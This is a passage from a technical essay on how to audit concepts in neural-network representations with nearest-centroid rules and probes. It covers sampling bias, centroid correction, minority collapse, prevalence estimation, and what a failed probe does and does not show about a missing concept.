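Duplicating the examples of the smaller class doesn't help, because 100 copies of each of 10 examples have the same centroid as the original 10. Blagus and Lusa found that duplication gave most classifiers almost no improvement. It can do harm if the auditor then applies the correction and counts the copies as separate examples, because the formula would subtract 1 instead of 100.

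The number of dimensions matters as much as the number of examples, because each dimension adds to $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$. In *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, a centroid rule applied to standardised measurements was among the methods least sensitive to uneven samples when there were few measurements per case. With 80 cases and 1,000 measurements per case, it too was much more accurate on the larger class.

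An auditor might therefore keep only the dimensions on which the concepts differ most, but choosing them from the same uneven sample introduces another bias. The small class has noisier averages, so its average is wrong by chance on many of the chosen dimensions. New examples of the small class don't share these errors and so look more like the large class. The auditor should choose the dimensions on separate examples, or repeat the choice within each balanced draw as Blagus and Lusa did.

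The auditor's method for choosing how many dimensions to keep also matters. Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *Improved shrunken centroid classifiers for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, studied a variant of the nearest-centroid rule that pulls the centroids towards the overall average and ignores any measurement on which the shrunken centroids coincide. They simulated 90 cases of one class and 10 of the other, each with 10,000 measurements, 100 of which had class means one standard deviation apart. Over all the measurements, the excess is 1,000 for the small class and 111 for the large one, while the squared distance between the true centroids is 100.

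| How the amount of pull was chosen | Uninformative measurements kept | Accuracy, large class | Accuracy, small class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall accuracy | 9,184 | 95% | 11% |
| Highest geometric mean of the two class accuracies | 602 | 63% | 64% |

A rule that always chose the large class would have an overall accuracy of 90% but a geometric mean of zero.

They also simulated a class of 20 cases lying between two classes of 100. The usual tuning gave 4% accuracy on the middle class, and the new tuning gave 31%. Accuracy was also about 31% when all three classes had 100 cases, so the remaining errors came mainly from the class's position in the middle. An audit of "mild pain" against "no pain" and "severe pain" could have both problems, because mild pain lies between the other two and may have fewer examples.

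Cosine similarity has a related bias. Noise adds $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/n$ to the expected squared length of a centroid but doesn't change its average dot product with a new example. If the true centroid has a squared length of 100 and noise adds another 100, a positive cosine similarity shrinks by about 30%, so the small class again looks farther away. Dividing by the corrected length, $\sqrt{\|\hat\mu_c\|^2-\hat\tau_c^2/n_c}$, removes most of the bias, unless there is so much noise that the difference under the square root is close to zero or negative.

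An auditor can test for this problem by choosing a concept that the rule labels well and recomputing its centroid from only 10 examples, with all other centroids unchanged. If the concept's recall falls as low as that of the rare concepts, then the rare concepts' low recall is weak evidence about the model.

### A lopsided sample drags the centroid

Even with thousands of examples, a centroid can be in the wrong place if the sample contains too many examples of one kind. Suppose sentences about Argentina form two tight groups along a line, with football at 0 and politics at 6, and the centroid for Chile is at 10. If the Argentine sentences are split evenly between the two subjects, their centroid is at 3 and the boundary with Chile is at 6.5, so both groups get the right label. If 90% are about football, the centroid moves to 0.6 and the boundary to 5.3, so the rule labels all the political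 sentences "Chile".

In general, if a share $p$ of the Argentine sentences are political, the centroid is at $6p$ and the boundary at $5+3p$. When $p$ is less than one third, the boundary is below 6 and the rule mislabels the whole political group. Collecting more examples in the same proportions doesn't help, and neither does subtracting the excess, because the centroid is already an accurate estimate of the wrong average. The problem is easy to miss because a test set with the same 90/10 mix would show 90% recall for Argentina. The auditor should report recall by subgroup. If the errors are concentrated in the less common subgroups, dragging is a likely cause.

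One remedy is to average each subgroup separately and then average the results, so that football and politics count equally. This makes the centroid noisier. With 90 sentences about football and 10 about politics, it is about as precise as an ordinary average of 36 sentences, so the correction for the excess should use 36 instead of 100. Another remedy is to give each subgroup its own centroid.

Neither remedy determines which subgroups to use or how much weight each should get. Equal weights are reasonable if the audit tests whether the model recognises Argentina across subjects. If it tests how the model handles a particular newspaper, the weights should match that newspaper's coverage. Either way, the auditor should report the weights and check how many labels change when the weights change.

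Context can also drag centroids in text, though less visibly, because a model's representation of a word depends on what came before it. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) shows how this can create a pattern among centroids. Jerpelea used Google's language model Gemma-2-2B to write 400,000 short documents while pushing its representations in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction was a hidden state that usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens and then moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small, 110-million-parameter language model on these documents and averaged its representations for each state.

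In some of the later layers, a plot of the eight centroids along the two directions of greatest variance showed a ring with the states in the right order. This ring could appear even if the model had not learned how the states were connected, because the representation may still reflect the previous state just after a switch. For example, state 3 can only follow state 2 or state 4, so its examples would include traces of both, which would pull its centroid towards theirs.

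Jerpelea then recomputed the centroids using only tokens from before the first switch in each document, where the context contained no earlier state. The ring disappeared from the plot, but a more targeted search found one in other directions. This ring accounted for 38% of the variance among the centroids, and the true order of the eight states fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In two comparison models that hadn't been trained on the ring, the true order did not fit unusually well.

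The ranking is good evidence that some of the ring is real, although the ring is weak. Averaged over all possible orders, a ring accounts for 2/7 of the variance, or 29%, wherever the eight centroids lie. The study is a single-author preprint about one small model, and it didn't test whether the ring affects the model's output. Its most useful result for auditors is that a convincing pattern disappeared from the plot when the sampling changed. An auditor who takes sentences about Chile from articles that have just discussed Argentina could find the two centroids close together for the same reason. The auditor can avoid this by presenting each sentence on its own or by placing the same range of texts before both concepts' sentences.

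### The mix in the audit differs from the mix in use

Centroids and labels that perform as well as an audit reports can still mislead someone who applies them to a different population. Suppose a rule for "sentence about causation" labels 90% of such sentences and wrongly labels 5% of the others. In an audit set that is half causal, 95% of the labelled sentences are about causation. In a collection of 10,000 sentences where 1% are causal, the rule labels 90 of the 100 causal sentences and 495 of the 9,900 others. Precision, the share of labels that are right, is then 90 out of 585, or 15%. The concept would also appear to occur in 5.85% of sentences, nearly six times its true prevalence.

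The true prevalence can be recovered if the error rates are known. Let $r$ be the recall, $f$ the false-positive rate, $\pi$ the prevalence and $q$ the share of sentences that get the label. Then $q = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$, and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f} = \frac{0.0585-0.05}{0.90-0.05} = 0.01 .$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

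For rare concepts, the estimated prevalence depends heavily on $f$. If the auditor estimated the 5% from 1,000 sentences without the concept, the 95% margin of error on $f$ is about ±1.4 percentage points. The estimated prevalence could then be anywhere from −0.6% to 2.6%, so the audit couldn't show that the concept occurs at all. Narrowing the margin on the prevalence to half a point would take about 10,000 such sentences. The formula also assumes that $r$ and $f$ are the same in the new collection. A collection with many sentences about order in time, which the rule easily misclassifies as causation, would have a higher $f$, so it is best to estimate $f$ from a labelled random sample of the new collection.

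With several concepts, the same reasoning uses the whole confusion matrix. If the rule made errors at the rates in the invented matrix for Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, it would label a collection with equally many sentences about each country 59% "Argentina", 25% "Chile" and 16% "Uruguay". The auditor can recover the true shares by solving the equations

$$q_k = \sum_c \pi_c\, P(\text{label } k \mid \text{concept } c),$$

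one for each label $k$. If two concepts get nearly the same mix of labels, however, small errors in the matrix cause large errors in the solution.

The correction recovers totals but doesn't make individual labels more accurate. Someone who needs to trust individual labels can use a stricter distance threshold. If a stricter threshold cut recall to 60% and false positives to 0.2%, precision at 1% prevalence would rise from 15% to 75%. Precision should also be compared with prevalence, because labels assigned at random are right as often as the concept occurs. For a concept that applies to 90% of the sentences, random labels would have a precision of 90%.

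A difference in class mix between the audit examples and the new examples can change the labels if the auditor centres each set separately. Suppose two concepts lie at −1 and 1 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If 90% of the audit examples belong to the first, their average is −0.8, and centring moves the centroids to −0.2 and 1.8 and the boundary to 0.8. New examples with an even mix average 0, so centring does not move them. Those of the second concept still average 1, only 0.2 past the boundary, and recall for that concept falls from 98% to 66%. Blagus and Lusa likewise found that centring each measurement lowered accuracy when the training and test sets had different mixes, but not when the mixes were the same. The auditor can avoid the problem by subtracting the average of the audit examples from both sets.

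### When the model itself saw few examples

Even if the auditor's sample is adequate, the model's rare concepts may really lie close together because the model learned them from few examples. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known evidence for this effect in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* and named it minority collapse. They studied an idealised network in which training can place the last layer's representations anywhere, subject to a limit on their size. When some classes had many more training examples than others, the output weights of the rare classes moved closer together. Once the ratio of common to rare examples passed a certain threshold, those weights became identical, so the network would give all the rare classes equal probability on any input.

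They then found the same effect in real image classifiers trained on ten classes of photographs or clothing pictures. In one test, each rare class had 5 or 6 training images, and each common class had either equally few or 1,000 times as many. Accuracy on the rare classes was lower when the common classes had more images, sometimes below 10%, even though the rare classes had the same number of images in both cases.

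Later work suggests that collapse is complete only under extreme conditions. According to *Imbalance Trouble* (2022), it depends critically on weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. With a small penalty, complete collapse required common classes to have over 1,000 times as many examples as rare ones. In Fang and colleagues' own experiments with one architecture, ResNet18, seven common classes had 5,000 photographs each, and collapse was complete only when each rare class had one. *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) also used one image for each of three rare classes, against 1,000 for each of seven common ones, and found the rare classes' output weights hardly distinguishable.

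These results are about output weights, whereas a nearest-centroid audit compares average representations. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) covers the averages too, in an idealised network whose representations can't contain negative numbers. With $K$ classes and $N$ training examples in total, the centroid of class $k$ shrinks to zero if its number of examples $n_k$ satisfies

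$$n_k \le N^2\,\frac{K}{K-1}\,\lambda_W\lambda_H ,$$

where $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$ are the penalties on large weights and large representations. All classes below the threshold therefore have the same centroid. Above it, the centroids are at right angles to each other. With 10 classes, 10,000 examples and $\lambda_W\lambda_H = 10^{-7}$, the threshold is 11 examples. Doubling the total to 20,000 raises it to 44, so adding examples of common classes can make a rare class collapse without any change to its own examples. This fits the drop in accuracy that Fang and colleagues observed.

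A developer may be able to prevent the effect by averaging the training loss within each class first and then across classes. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, prove that the centroids of an idealised network trained this way spread out evenly. The averaging changes what the network learns by giving each example from a rare class more weight, whereas duplicating examples after training changes only the auditor's sample.

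It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The experiments described here examined image classifiers on the same classes they were trained to distinguish. A language model learns to predict words, and its last layer isn't trained specifically to separate countries such as Uruguay and Paraguay. It may still represent rarely mentioned countries similarly to one another, but these studies don't show that it does.

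An auditor can check whether two rare concepts lie close together by measuring the distance between their estimated centroids, but noise inflates this distance. The expected squared distance is too large by the sum of the two centroids' excesses. *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022) subtracts this sum when it compares classes with few examples in 512 dimensions. In the 1,000-dimensional example, two concepts with 10 examples each and the same true centroid would appear about 14 units apart, while two concepts with 1,000 examples each and true centroids 5 units apart would appear 5.2 units apart. Without the correction, an auditor would conclude that the rare concepts are farther apart.

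Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare patterns of brain activity. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) warns that if some conditions are measured with more noise than others, the distances between them can show structure that isn't there. The usual solution, which *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) describes, is to split the data. For two concepts $b$ and $c$, the auditor computes the difference between their centroids in each half of the examples and takes the dot product of the two differences:

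$$\hat D = (\hat\mu_b^{(1)}-\hat\mu_c^{(1)})\cdot(\hat\mu_b^{(2)}-\hat\mu_c^{(2)}) .$$

The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average and the expected value is the true squared distance. If the centroids coincide, the result varies around zero and is often negative.

The estimate is unbiased but noisy. With 10 examples of each concept in 1,000 dimensions and identical true centroids, its standard deviation is about 13 for a single split and about 9 when averaged over many splits. A true squared distance of 25 would therefore be hard to distinguish from zero. *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (2026) recommends replacing the usual cross-validated straight-line distance with either a generalised form of it or a distance corrected for the spread within each class, and finds both more reliable. However, the best remedy is to collect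 more examples. The auditor can write 500 new sentences about Uruguay even if the model's training data contained very few.

The table shows what an auditor would expect to see for each of the four problems.

| Cause | Typical errors | Effect of many more examples in the same proportions | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy centroid | Rare concept labelled as a well-sampled one | Errors from noise disappear | Subtract the excess or use repeated balanced draws |
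| Dragged centroid | One subgroup mislabelled | Errors remain | Reweight the subgroups or give each a centroid |
| Different prevalence | Recall unchanged, precision and apparent shares differ | Difference remains | Recalculate for the new population |
| Concepts merged in the model | Rare concepts confused with each other, sometimes also with common ones | Errors remain | Report the overlap as a finding |

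An auditor can't identify a merged representation from the pattern of errors alone, because Fang and colleagues' networks also mistook many images from rare classes for common ones. The evidence would be stronger if the split-half distance stayed near zero with hundreds of varied examples per concept and a trained probe also failed at the same layer. The auditor should then repeat both tests at earlier layers, because the theory of minority collapse describes only the last layer.

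Even if the representations of two concepts do overlap, a shortage of training examples may not be the cause. The model might represent them similarly because they occur in similar contexts or because distinguishing them never improved its predictions. To attribute the overlap to rarity, an auditor would need to know how often each concept occurred in training and, ideally, compare models trained with more and fewer examples of them.

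## What a failed label says about a missing concept

If the nearest-centroid rule labels sentences about Uruguay no better than chance, that is far from enough to show that the model has no concept of Uruguay.

Kim, Choi and colleagues make this inference clearly in *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025). They studied a neural network that forecasts rainfall over Korea from radar images, and asked whether it distinguishes the mechanisms behind the rain, such as a typhoon or a stationary front. For each concept, they trained a linear support vector machine, a probe with a flat boundary, on the activations of one layer. The probes averaged about 77% accuracy. The researchers write that if a simple model can't identify a concept from these activations, "it indicates that the concept is not captured by this space".

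Kim and colleagues apply the idea to light rain. Their probes did relatively badly on concepts such as drizzle, and they suggest that the network has insufficient representations of them. This is plausible because the network's training objective favoured heavy rain, but other explanations fit the same result. Inferring an insufficient representation from poor performance is even less safe with the nearest-centroid rule, which is more restricted than a linear probe.

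To get from "examples of the concept are not labelled correctly" to "the model lacks the concept", an auditor needs five premises:

1. The reference labels are right.
2. The centroids are well estimated.
3. If the model had the concept, it would show at this layer and token position.
4. A concept that the model has forms one compact cluster, so its examples lie closest to their own centroid.
5. Whatever the model has can be read by a rule this simple.

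### Labels, centroids and location

Wrong reference labels can make any concept look absent. Kim and colleagues took their labels from forecasters' reports and acknowledge that the quality of these reports depends on who wrote them. Some reports described individual rain systems, while other sources described a date and time. The team cut each radar image into separate areas of rain, so a label for a date and time could be attached to an area it doesn't describe. Forecasters may also agree less about drizzle than about typhoons, which a second annotator could check.

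A poor estimate can have the same effect. With centroids, the usual cause is a small class whose centroid looks too far away, but small samples also make trained probes less accurate. When Kim and colleagues used a small neural network as a probe, its F1 score averaged 0.58 over concepts, compared with 0.77 for the linear probes. They take this as support for simple probes. But such a network can reproduce any flat boundary the linear probes find, so the comparison also shows that a probe can fail on concepts that are readable. The network had 22,680 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, which makes more than 22 million weights, and there were probably too few examples to learn them all.

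The choice of layer also matters. Kim and colleagues tested the rainfall network at its bottleneck, the layer where the image is most compressed. The network is a U-Net, a design in which later layers also receive the output of earlier ones directly, so information about drizzle could reach the forecast without passing through the bottleneck. Testing only the last token in a language model would be an equivalent mistake if the model still stored the country at the tokens of a person's name.

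### What the centroids reveal about linear probes

The nearest-centroid rule fails if the examples don't gather around their own centroid, even with sound labels, precise centroids and the right layer. A trained linear probe might still succeed. In *LEACE*, a paper on erasing concepts from representations, Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove exactly when a linear probe can't succeed.

Let $X$ be a representation with a finite mean and $Z$ its class, where every class has a positive probability. A linear predictor $\eta(x) = Wx + b$ gives each class a score, and a constant predictor gives the same scores whatever the input. A loss function $L$ measures how bad the scores are. The theorem covers all non-negative losses that are convex in the scores, including squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. These two statements are equivalent:

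- Every class has the same mean, so $E[X \mid Z=i] = E[X]$ for every class $i$.
- For every such loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.

Equal means rule out a useful linear predictor because the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average:

$$E[L(WX+b,\,Z)] \;\ge\; E[L(W\,E[X\mid Z]+b,\,Z)] \;=\; E[L(W\,E[X]+b,\,Z)] .$$

The last expression is the loss of a constant predictor. For the converse, take two classes with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, where the first has frequency $\pi$. Start from the best constant predictor under cross-entropy and let a weight vector $w$ grow from zero. The gradient of the loss at that point is

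$$-\pi(1-\pi)(\mu_1-\mu_2),$$

so unless the means coincide, a small step in the direction $\mu_1-\mu_2$ lowers the loss.

Nearest-centroid labels can therefore be poor even when the representation contains plenty of linear information about the concept. If the true centroids differ at all, some linear predictor beats a constant. The theorem doesn't give the size of this improvement, which can be small. If two round concepts have centroids 0.1 standard deviations apart, no rule is right more than 52% of the time. But a linear predictor can also do much better than the centroid rule, as in the earlier example with a stretched spread and in Henry's comparison.

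To rule out linear information, an auditor has to show that the centroids coincide. Estimated centroids never coincide exactly, so the auditor can show at most that the distance between them is below a stated limit. That limit should be in standard deviations after whitening by the within-class covariance.

A linear classifier can be accurate even when two concepts have equal means, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose all examples of one concept lie at 0 on a line, while 90% of the other concept's examples lie at 1 and 10% at −9. Both means are 0, but a threshold at 0.5 labels 95% of examples correctly if the concepts are equally common. No linear predictor can achieve a lower cross-entropy than a constant prediction here, because confident scores for the examples at 1 would incur a large loss on those at −9. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUC, which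 measures ranking and would be 0.9 in this example.

### Information that no linear probe can find

A layer can also encode a concept nonlinearly when the class means are equal. Suppose a layer represents the tone of a sentence on one axis, with praise at 1 and complaint at −1, and the event it describes on another, with good events at 1 and bad ones at −1. "Wonderful, another delay" praises a bad event, so it lies at (1, −1). If sarcastic sentences are those whose tone doesn't match the event, they lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and sincere ones lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). When all four combinations are equally common, both centroids are at (0, 0). Neither the centroid rule nor a linear predictor under a convex loss can then do better than a constant, although the two coordinates together determine whether a sentence is sarcastic.

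The next layer could make the concept easy to find. Two ordinary units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero can compute

$$\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,\,-x_1-x_2) = |x_1+x_2| ,$$

which is 0 for sarcastic sentences and 2 for sincere ones. The centroids now differ, and the nearest-centroid rule labels every sentence correctly.

It is debatable whether the model already has the concept of sarcasm at the earlier layer, where it has the ingredients but may never combine them. A flexible probe could learn to combine them itself, so it would succeed whether or not the model does. Kim and colleagues are therefore right that a complex probe's success is hard to interpret, but this doesn't make a simple probe's failure conclusive.

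Kim and colleagues also argue that a well-trained network's representations should approximate a Hilbert kernel space, in which a linear classifier is enough, but they don't test this directly. Training pushes a network's representations to separate the categories it must predict, here eight levels of rainfall intensity, by the last layer. It does much less to make every mechanism that a forecaster can name linearly separable at the bottleneck.

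*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a more general argument. If a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, the model must represent them differently, but identical outputs may only mean that the probe has merged two distinct representations. With straight-line distance and 50 concepts, a nearest-centroid label depends on at most 49 directions, so a representation in Qwen3-8B could change along at least 4,047 of its 4,096 directions without affecting the label. Two sentences labelled "Argentina" may therefore have representations that differ in ways that affect what the model does.

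Failed labels therefore can't prove that a concept is absent, but they still have some value. Almost any two sentences have slightly different representations, so a difference alone is a very weak criterion for having a concept.

### Why a failed probe is still evidence

A probe will fail if the information it is trained to find is absent. Yetman (2025) illustrates this with a translation model in *Representation in large language models*, a philosophical defence of the view that language models use representations. If a layer contained no information about whether the input was English or French, a probe trained to tell them apart would keep making errors. A probe's failure is therefore evidence that the model lacks a concept, to the extent that the probe would usually find the concept if the model had it.

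Bayes' theorem shows how much. Suppose a probe succeeds on 90% of comparable concepts that a model has and appears to succeed on 5% of those it lacks. If the auditor initially thought absence as likely as not, a failure raises its probability to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.95}{0.5\times 0.95+0.5\times 0.10} \approx 90\% .$$

This is strong evidence, although a better probe could still overturn it. If the probe finds only 40% of the concepts a model has, the same failure raises the probability that the concept is absent to only 61%. The result also depends on how likely absence seemed before the test. For a common concept that a large language model almost certainly learned, the auditor might start at 5%, and a failure by even the better of these two probes would raise that to only 33%. A failed nearest-centroid label is strong evidence only if the auditor knows how often the method finds comparable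 concepts.

A second argument for taking simple probes seriously is that the model itself may use its representations in a simple way. Belrose and colleagues state that if no classifier of a given kind can predict a concept, the model can't use it either, provided that this kind of classifier is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear classifiers nearly meet this condition at the end of a language model, which normalises the last representation and then computes its scores for the next word as a linear function of the result. If two concepts have the same mean after normalisation, each word's average score is the same for both. A concept that a linear probe can't find at that point therefore probably has little effect on the next word.

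The argument is weaker for centroids because the model's output weights need not point along the differences between centroids, so the model can use a concept linearly even where the nearest-centroid rule fails. It is also weaker at earlier layers, because the remaining layers can compute functions that no linear probe can, as the sarcasm example shows. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply their erasure method at every layer in turn to stop a deep network from using a concept.

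### Having, using and reporting a concept

Information about a concept can be present in a model that doesn't use it. Yetman compares this to a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory where it was printed, although someone navigating with the map doesn't use that information. He gives four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A successful probe provides evidence mainly for the first. Yetman leaves open whether all four conditions are necessary, so on his account an auditor can't prove that a representation is missing by showing that one of them fails.

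Failed behaviour doesn't prove that a concept is missing either. In Yetman's example, a driver who fails to collect her children may still have a map, because roadworks could have blocked every route.

*FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about sensor recordings from industrial robots, directly compares what a probe can read from a model with what the model answers. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, recordings with and without a fault. They trained linear probes on its representations and asked the model the same questions about the same test recordings. They repeated the probing on an untrained network and on simple statistics of the signals, such as means and maxima.

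| Source of the answer | Is there a fault? | Which of six faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 83% | 49% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 84% | 52% |
| Probe on signal statistics | 83% | 30% |
| Qwen3-4B's own answer | 37% | 13% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 17% |

On the first question, the model answered "yes" for every recording, but only 38% of them had a fault. Someone who looked only at the answers might conclude that the model can't distinguish faulty from healthy robots, although its representations do. If an auditor used the model's answers as reference labels, no recording would be labeled "healthy" and that concept would have no centroid.

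But the 83% is weak evidence that the model has learned what a fault is. The untrained network and the signal statistics did just as well, so the probe may have used information that passed through the model from its input. The probe was also trained on labelled recordings, whereas the model had to answer without any.

On the second question, the researchers come closer to claiming that a concept is absent. They describe a "representational gap" because probes of the trained and untrained networks both scored 45%, averaged over three random splits, so training had no detectable benefit. They add that a linear probe gives only a lower bound on what can be read, so they don't claim that the information is absent. This caution is justified because both probes scored far above guessing, which means both networks clearly held some information about the type of fault. The probes also used only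 the 256 directions with the most variance, which may have excluded relevant ones, and the test sets had at most 151 recordings, too few to rule out a modest benefit from training.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) deliberately left a concept out of the list their models used. They generated pictures of robots whose type depended on several body parts, including whether the feet were pointy or flat. Only six of the ten kinds of foot appeared in the training pictures. They tested concept bottleneck models, which first detect the listed concepts in a picture and then use them to predict the type. The list included the six kinds of foot seen in training but had no entry for "pointy".

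One of the models, a concept embedding model, represents each concept with a learned vector instead of a single number, so it can carry more information about the picture. Skirzyński and colleagues trained two linear probes to predict from the foot vectors whether a robot's feet were pointy, one using robots with unfamiliar feet and the other using the training robots. They tested both probes on other robots with unfamiliar feet. They also measured how much the foot shape changed the model's score for one type of robot.

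| Training run | Probe trained on unfamiliar feet | Probe trained on familiar feet | Effect on the model's score, familiar feet | Effect on the model's score, unfamiliar feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 89.9% | 11.3 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 99.4% | 57.6% | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 100.0% | 29.6% | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 100.0% | 47.5% | 13.3 | 0.9 |

In three of the four runs, an auditor with only the probe trained on familiar feet would have concluded that the foot shape was missing, even though the other probe decoded it almost perfectly. Centroids computed from familiar examples could fail on unfamiliar ones for the same reason.

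The near-perfect scores show that the vectors distinguish the pointy kinds of foot from the flat ones, but not that they encode a general concept of pointiness. Skirzyński and colleagues split the robots at random, so all four unfamiliar kinds of foot appeared in both the training and test sets. The probe could have learned to recognise each kind separately and memorised which ones were pointy. A stricter test would hold out one kind of foot entirely.

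The table also supports the case for simple probes. The model's own score responded more to the shape of unfamiliar feet in runs where the probe trained on familiar feet did better. Four runs are very few, but the pattern makes sense because the model's label predictor had also learned only from familiar feet. The failed probe was apparently a good guide to what the model could use, even though it didn't reliably show what the vectors contained.

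### Correct labels for the wrong reason

An auditor can also make the reverse error of crediting the model with a concept when the correct labels depend on something correlated with it, such as the pasture around horses. The bright band effect, for instance, can make rain look heavier on radar than it is, and Kim and colleagues' probes classified readings distorted by this effect as convection with almost 100% certainty. The convection probe may therefore respond partly to a strong radar signal.

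### From "not found" to "absent"

An auditor can choose a claim that fits the evidence. Each of the first four claims in the table also requires everything listed above it.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The nearest-centroid rule did not find the concept in these examples | Accuracy on held-out examples no better than with shuffled labels, reported with a margin of error |
| The examples don't gather around a centroid of their own at this layer and position | Reference labels that a second annotator confirms, enough varied examples, a correction for uneven samples, and the same result after whitening |
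| The concept is not linearly readable at this layer and position | A trained linear probe that also fails, with enough examples to detect an effect of a stated size |
| The methods tried can't read the concept anywhere in the model | Failures at every layer and relevant position, including with nonlinear probes, and evidence that the same methods find comparable concepts |
| The model doesn't use the concept in the tasks tested | Varied behavioural tests, and interventions on the representation that would have revealed an effect |
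| The concept is absent | Proof that the model receives no information about it |

The claim about use needs separate evidence and covers only the tasks tested.

An auditor can prove in special cases that a model lacks a concept, because the model's output can't contain more information about the concept than its input does. The simplest model that Skirzyński and colleagues tested comes close to such a case. Its label predictor receives only the listed concepts. Once a person has corrected them all, the six concepts about feet are false for every robot with unfamiliar feet, so the predictor gets the same foot information whether the feet are pointy or flat. It correctly labeled 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. When the list included foot shape, the figures were 91% and 93%.

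A language model that reads a sentence about Uruguay does receive the relevant information, so an auditor can't use this kind of proof. The auditor can claim at most that a thorough search with methods known to work found nothing. Kim and colleagues' evidence on light rain supports a narrower claim, that linear probes at the bottleneck had difficulty reproducing the forecasters' labels.

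## Testing a claim that a concept is missing

Suppose the nearest-centroid rule fails to separate sentences about causation from sentences about order in time. This is weak evidence that the model lacks the distinction unless the auditor has searched for it thoroughly. The auditor first settles on a decision rule, corrects problems with the samples and distances, and tries stronger readouts at every layer. A readout is any method of recovering a concept from representations, including all the probes described so far. The auditor then tests the search on cases with known answers, compares the result with the model's behaviour, and calculates how small a difference would have to be for the search to miss it.

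### Fixing the decision rule

An auditor who tries four readouts at 36 layers gets 144 scores, and can usually find one that fits the conclusion they expected. The auditor should therefore write down the decision rule before seeing any scores. The rule should specify the examples, layers, token positions, readouts, threshold and the smallest difference that would matter. It should also allow three outcomes: found, not found and not testable. Without the third, a test with too few examples would count as evidence that the concept is missing.

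Later changes to the rule need reporting even when they look harmless. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) pre-registered a probe that had to choose among three shapes and beat 33%, but then used one that chose among ten. The probe succeeded even though the test was harder, so the change did not weaken the result. If an audit ends in a null result, however, a switch to a harder test could be the cause.

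The threshold has to account for the number of tests. If the concept were nowhere in the model, about seven of 144 tests would pass at the 5% level. To set the threshold, the auditor can repeat the entire search a few hundred times, shuffling the labels and recording the best score each time. The concept counts as found only if the best real score beats 95% of the best shuffled ones. This protects against false discoveries but makes a real concept easier to miss. With 100 test examples, the required accuracy rises from about 58% for one test to about 67% for 144 independent tests.

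The auditor next repairs the known faults of the labels by adding a second annotator, varying the subjects, correcting for unequal samples, and whitening by the within-class covariance. If the rule still fails, the auditor tries other readouts.

### Trying stronger readouts

| Readout | What it can find | Common reason for missing a concept | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitened centroids | Concepts with different averages | Centroids close together | Examples gather around their own centroid |
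| Logistic regression | Any flat boundary | Too few examples for its weights | The concept is linearly readable |
| Nearest neighbours | Separate clusters, curved boundaries | Irrelevant variation dominates the distances | Similar representations tend to share the label |
| Small neural network | Curved boundaries | Too few examples for its many weights | The information is there, but the network may have assembled the concept itself |

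The auditor should run all four because a more flexible readout can do worse than a simpler one, as Kim and colleagues found with their rainfall probes.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows both why it helps to try several readouts and how they can be misread. The study covers 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, in six language models. It first used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an earlier representation and ranks the possible next tokens. In ten combinations of task and model, the right answer was rarely among the top ten tokens at any layer, although adding a task vector to the representation made the model answer correctly. A small neural network recovered the answer in five of these. For first letters in one Gemma model, the logit lens had the right answer in its top ten 8% of the time, while the network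 reached 91%, and 35% with shuffled labels.

Nadaf concludes that the other five cases are invisible to every readout tried. Three of them concern the colours of objects, where the network scored 82–88% across the six models but did as well or better with shuffled labels, at 88–99%. There are few common colours, so ten guesses cover most of them whatever the representation contains. Nadaf is right not to count the high scores as discoveries, but the shuffled-label scores are so high that real information could hardly improve on them. These three cases are better described as not testable, and a stricter score that allowed only one guess might settle them.

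How the control labels are made also matters. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) concludes that one position in a set of vision-language models carries no information specific to the answer, partly because probes there scored less than 10 points above a control. The test had 191 multiple-choice questions, and the control gave each a random letter from A to D with equal probability. The real answer was A or B for 74% of the questions. A probe that always chose "A" would match 37% of the real labels and roughly a quarter of the random ones, so it could score about 10 points above the control without using the representation. Shuffling the real labels avoids this problem because it keeps each letter's frequency the same.

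Labels of related examples should be shuffled as a group, as they were in Rana's controls. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018) warn in *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses* that subclasses, such as several recordings from one person, bias both accuracy and its significance tests. *Refit the Probe* (2026) keeps such groups together by shuffling the labels of whole sequences, but it uses only ten shuffles. If the real score beats all $R$ shuffled scores, the p-value is $1/(R+1)$, the smallest the test can give. Ten shuffles therefore can't establish significance at the 5% level, which requires at least 19.

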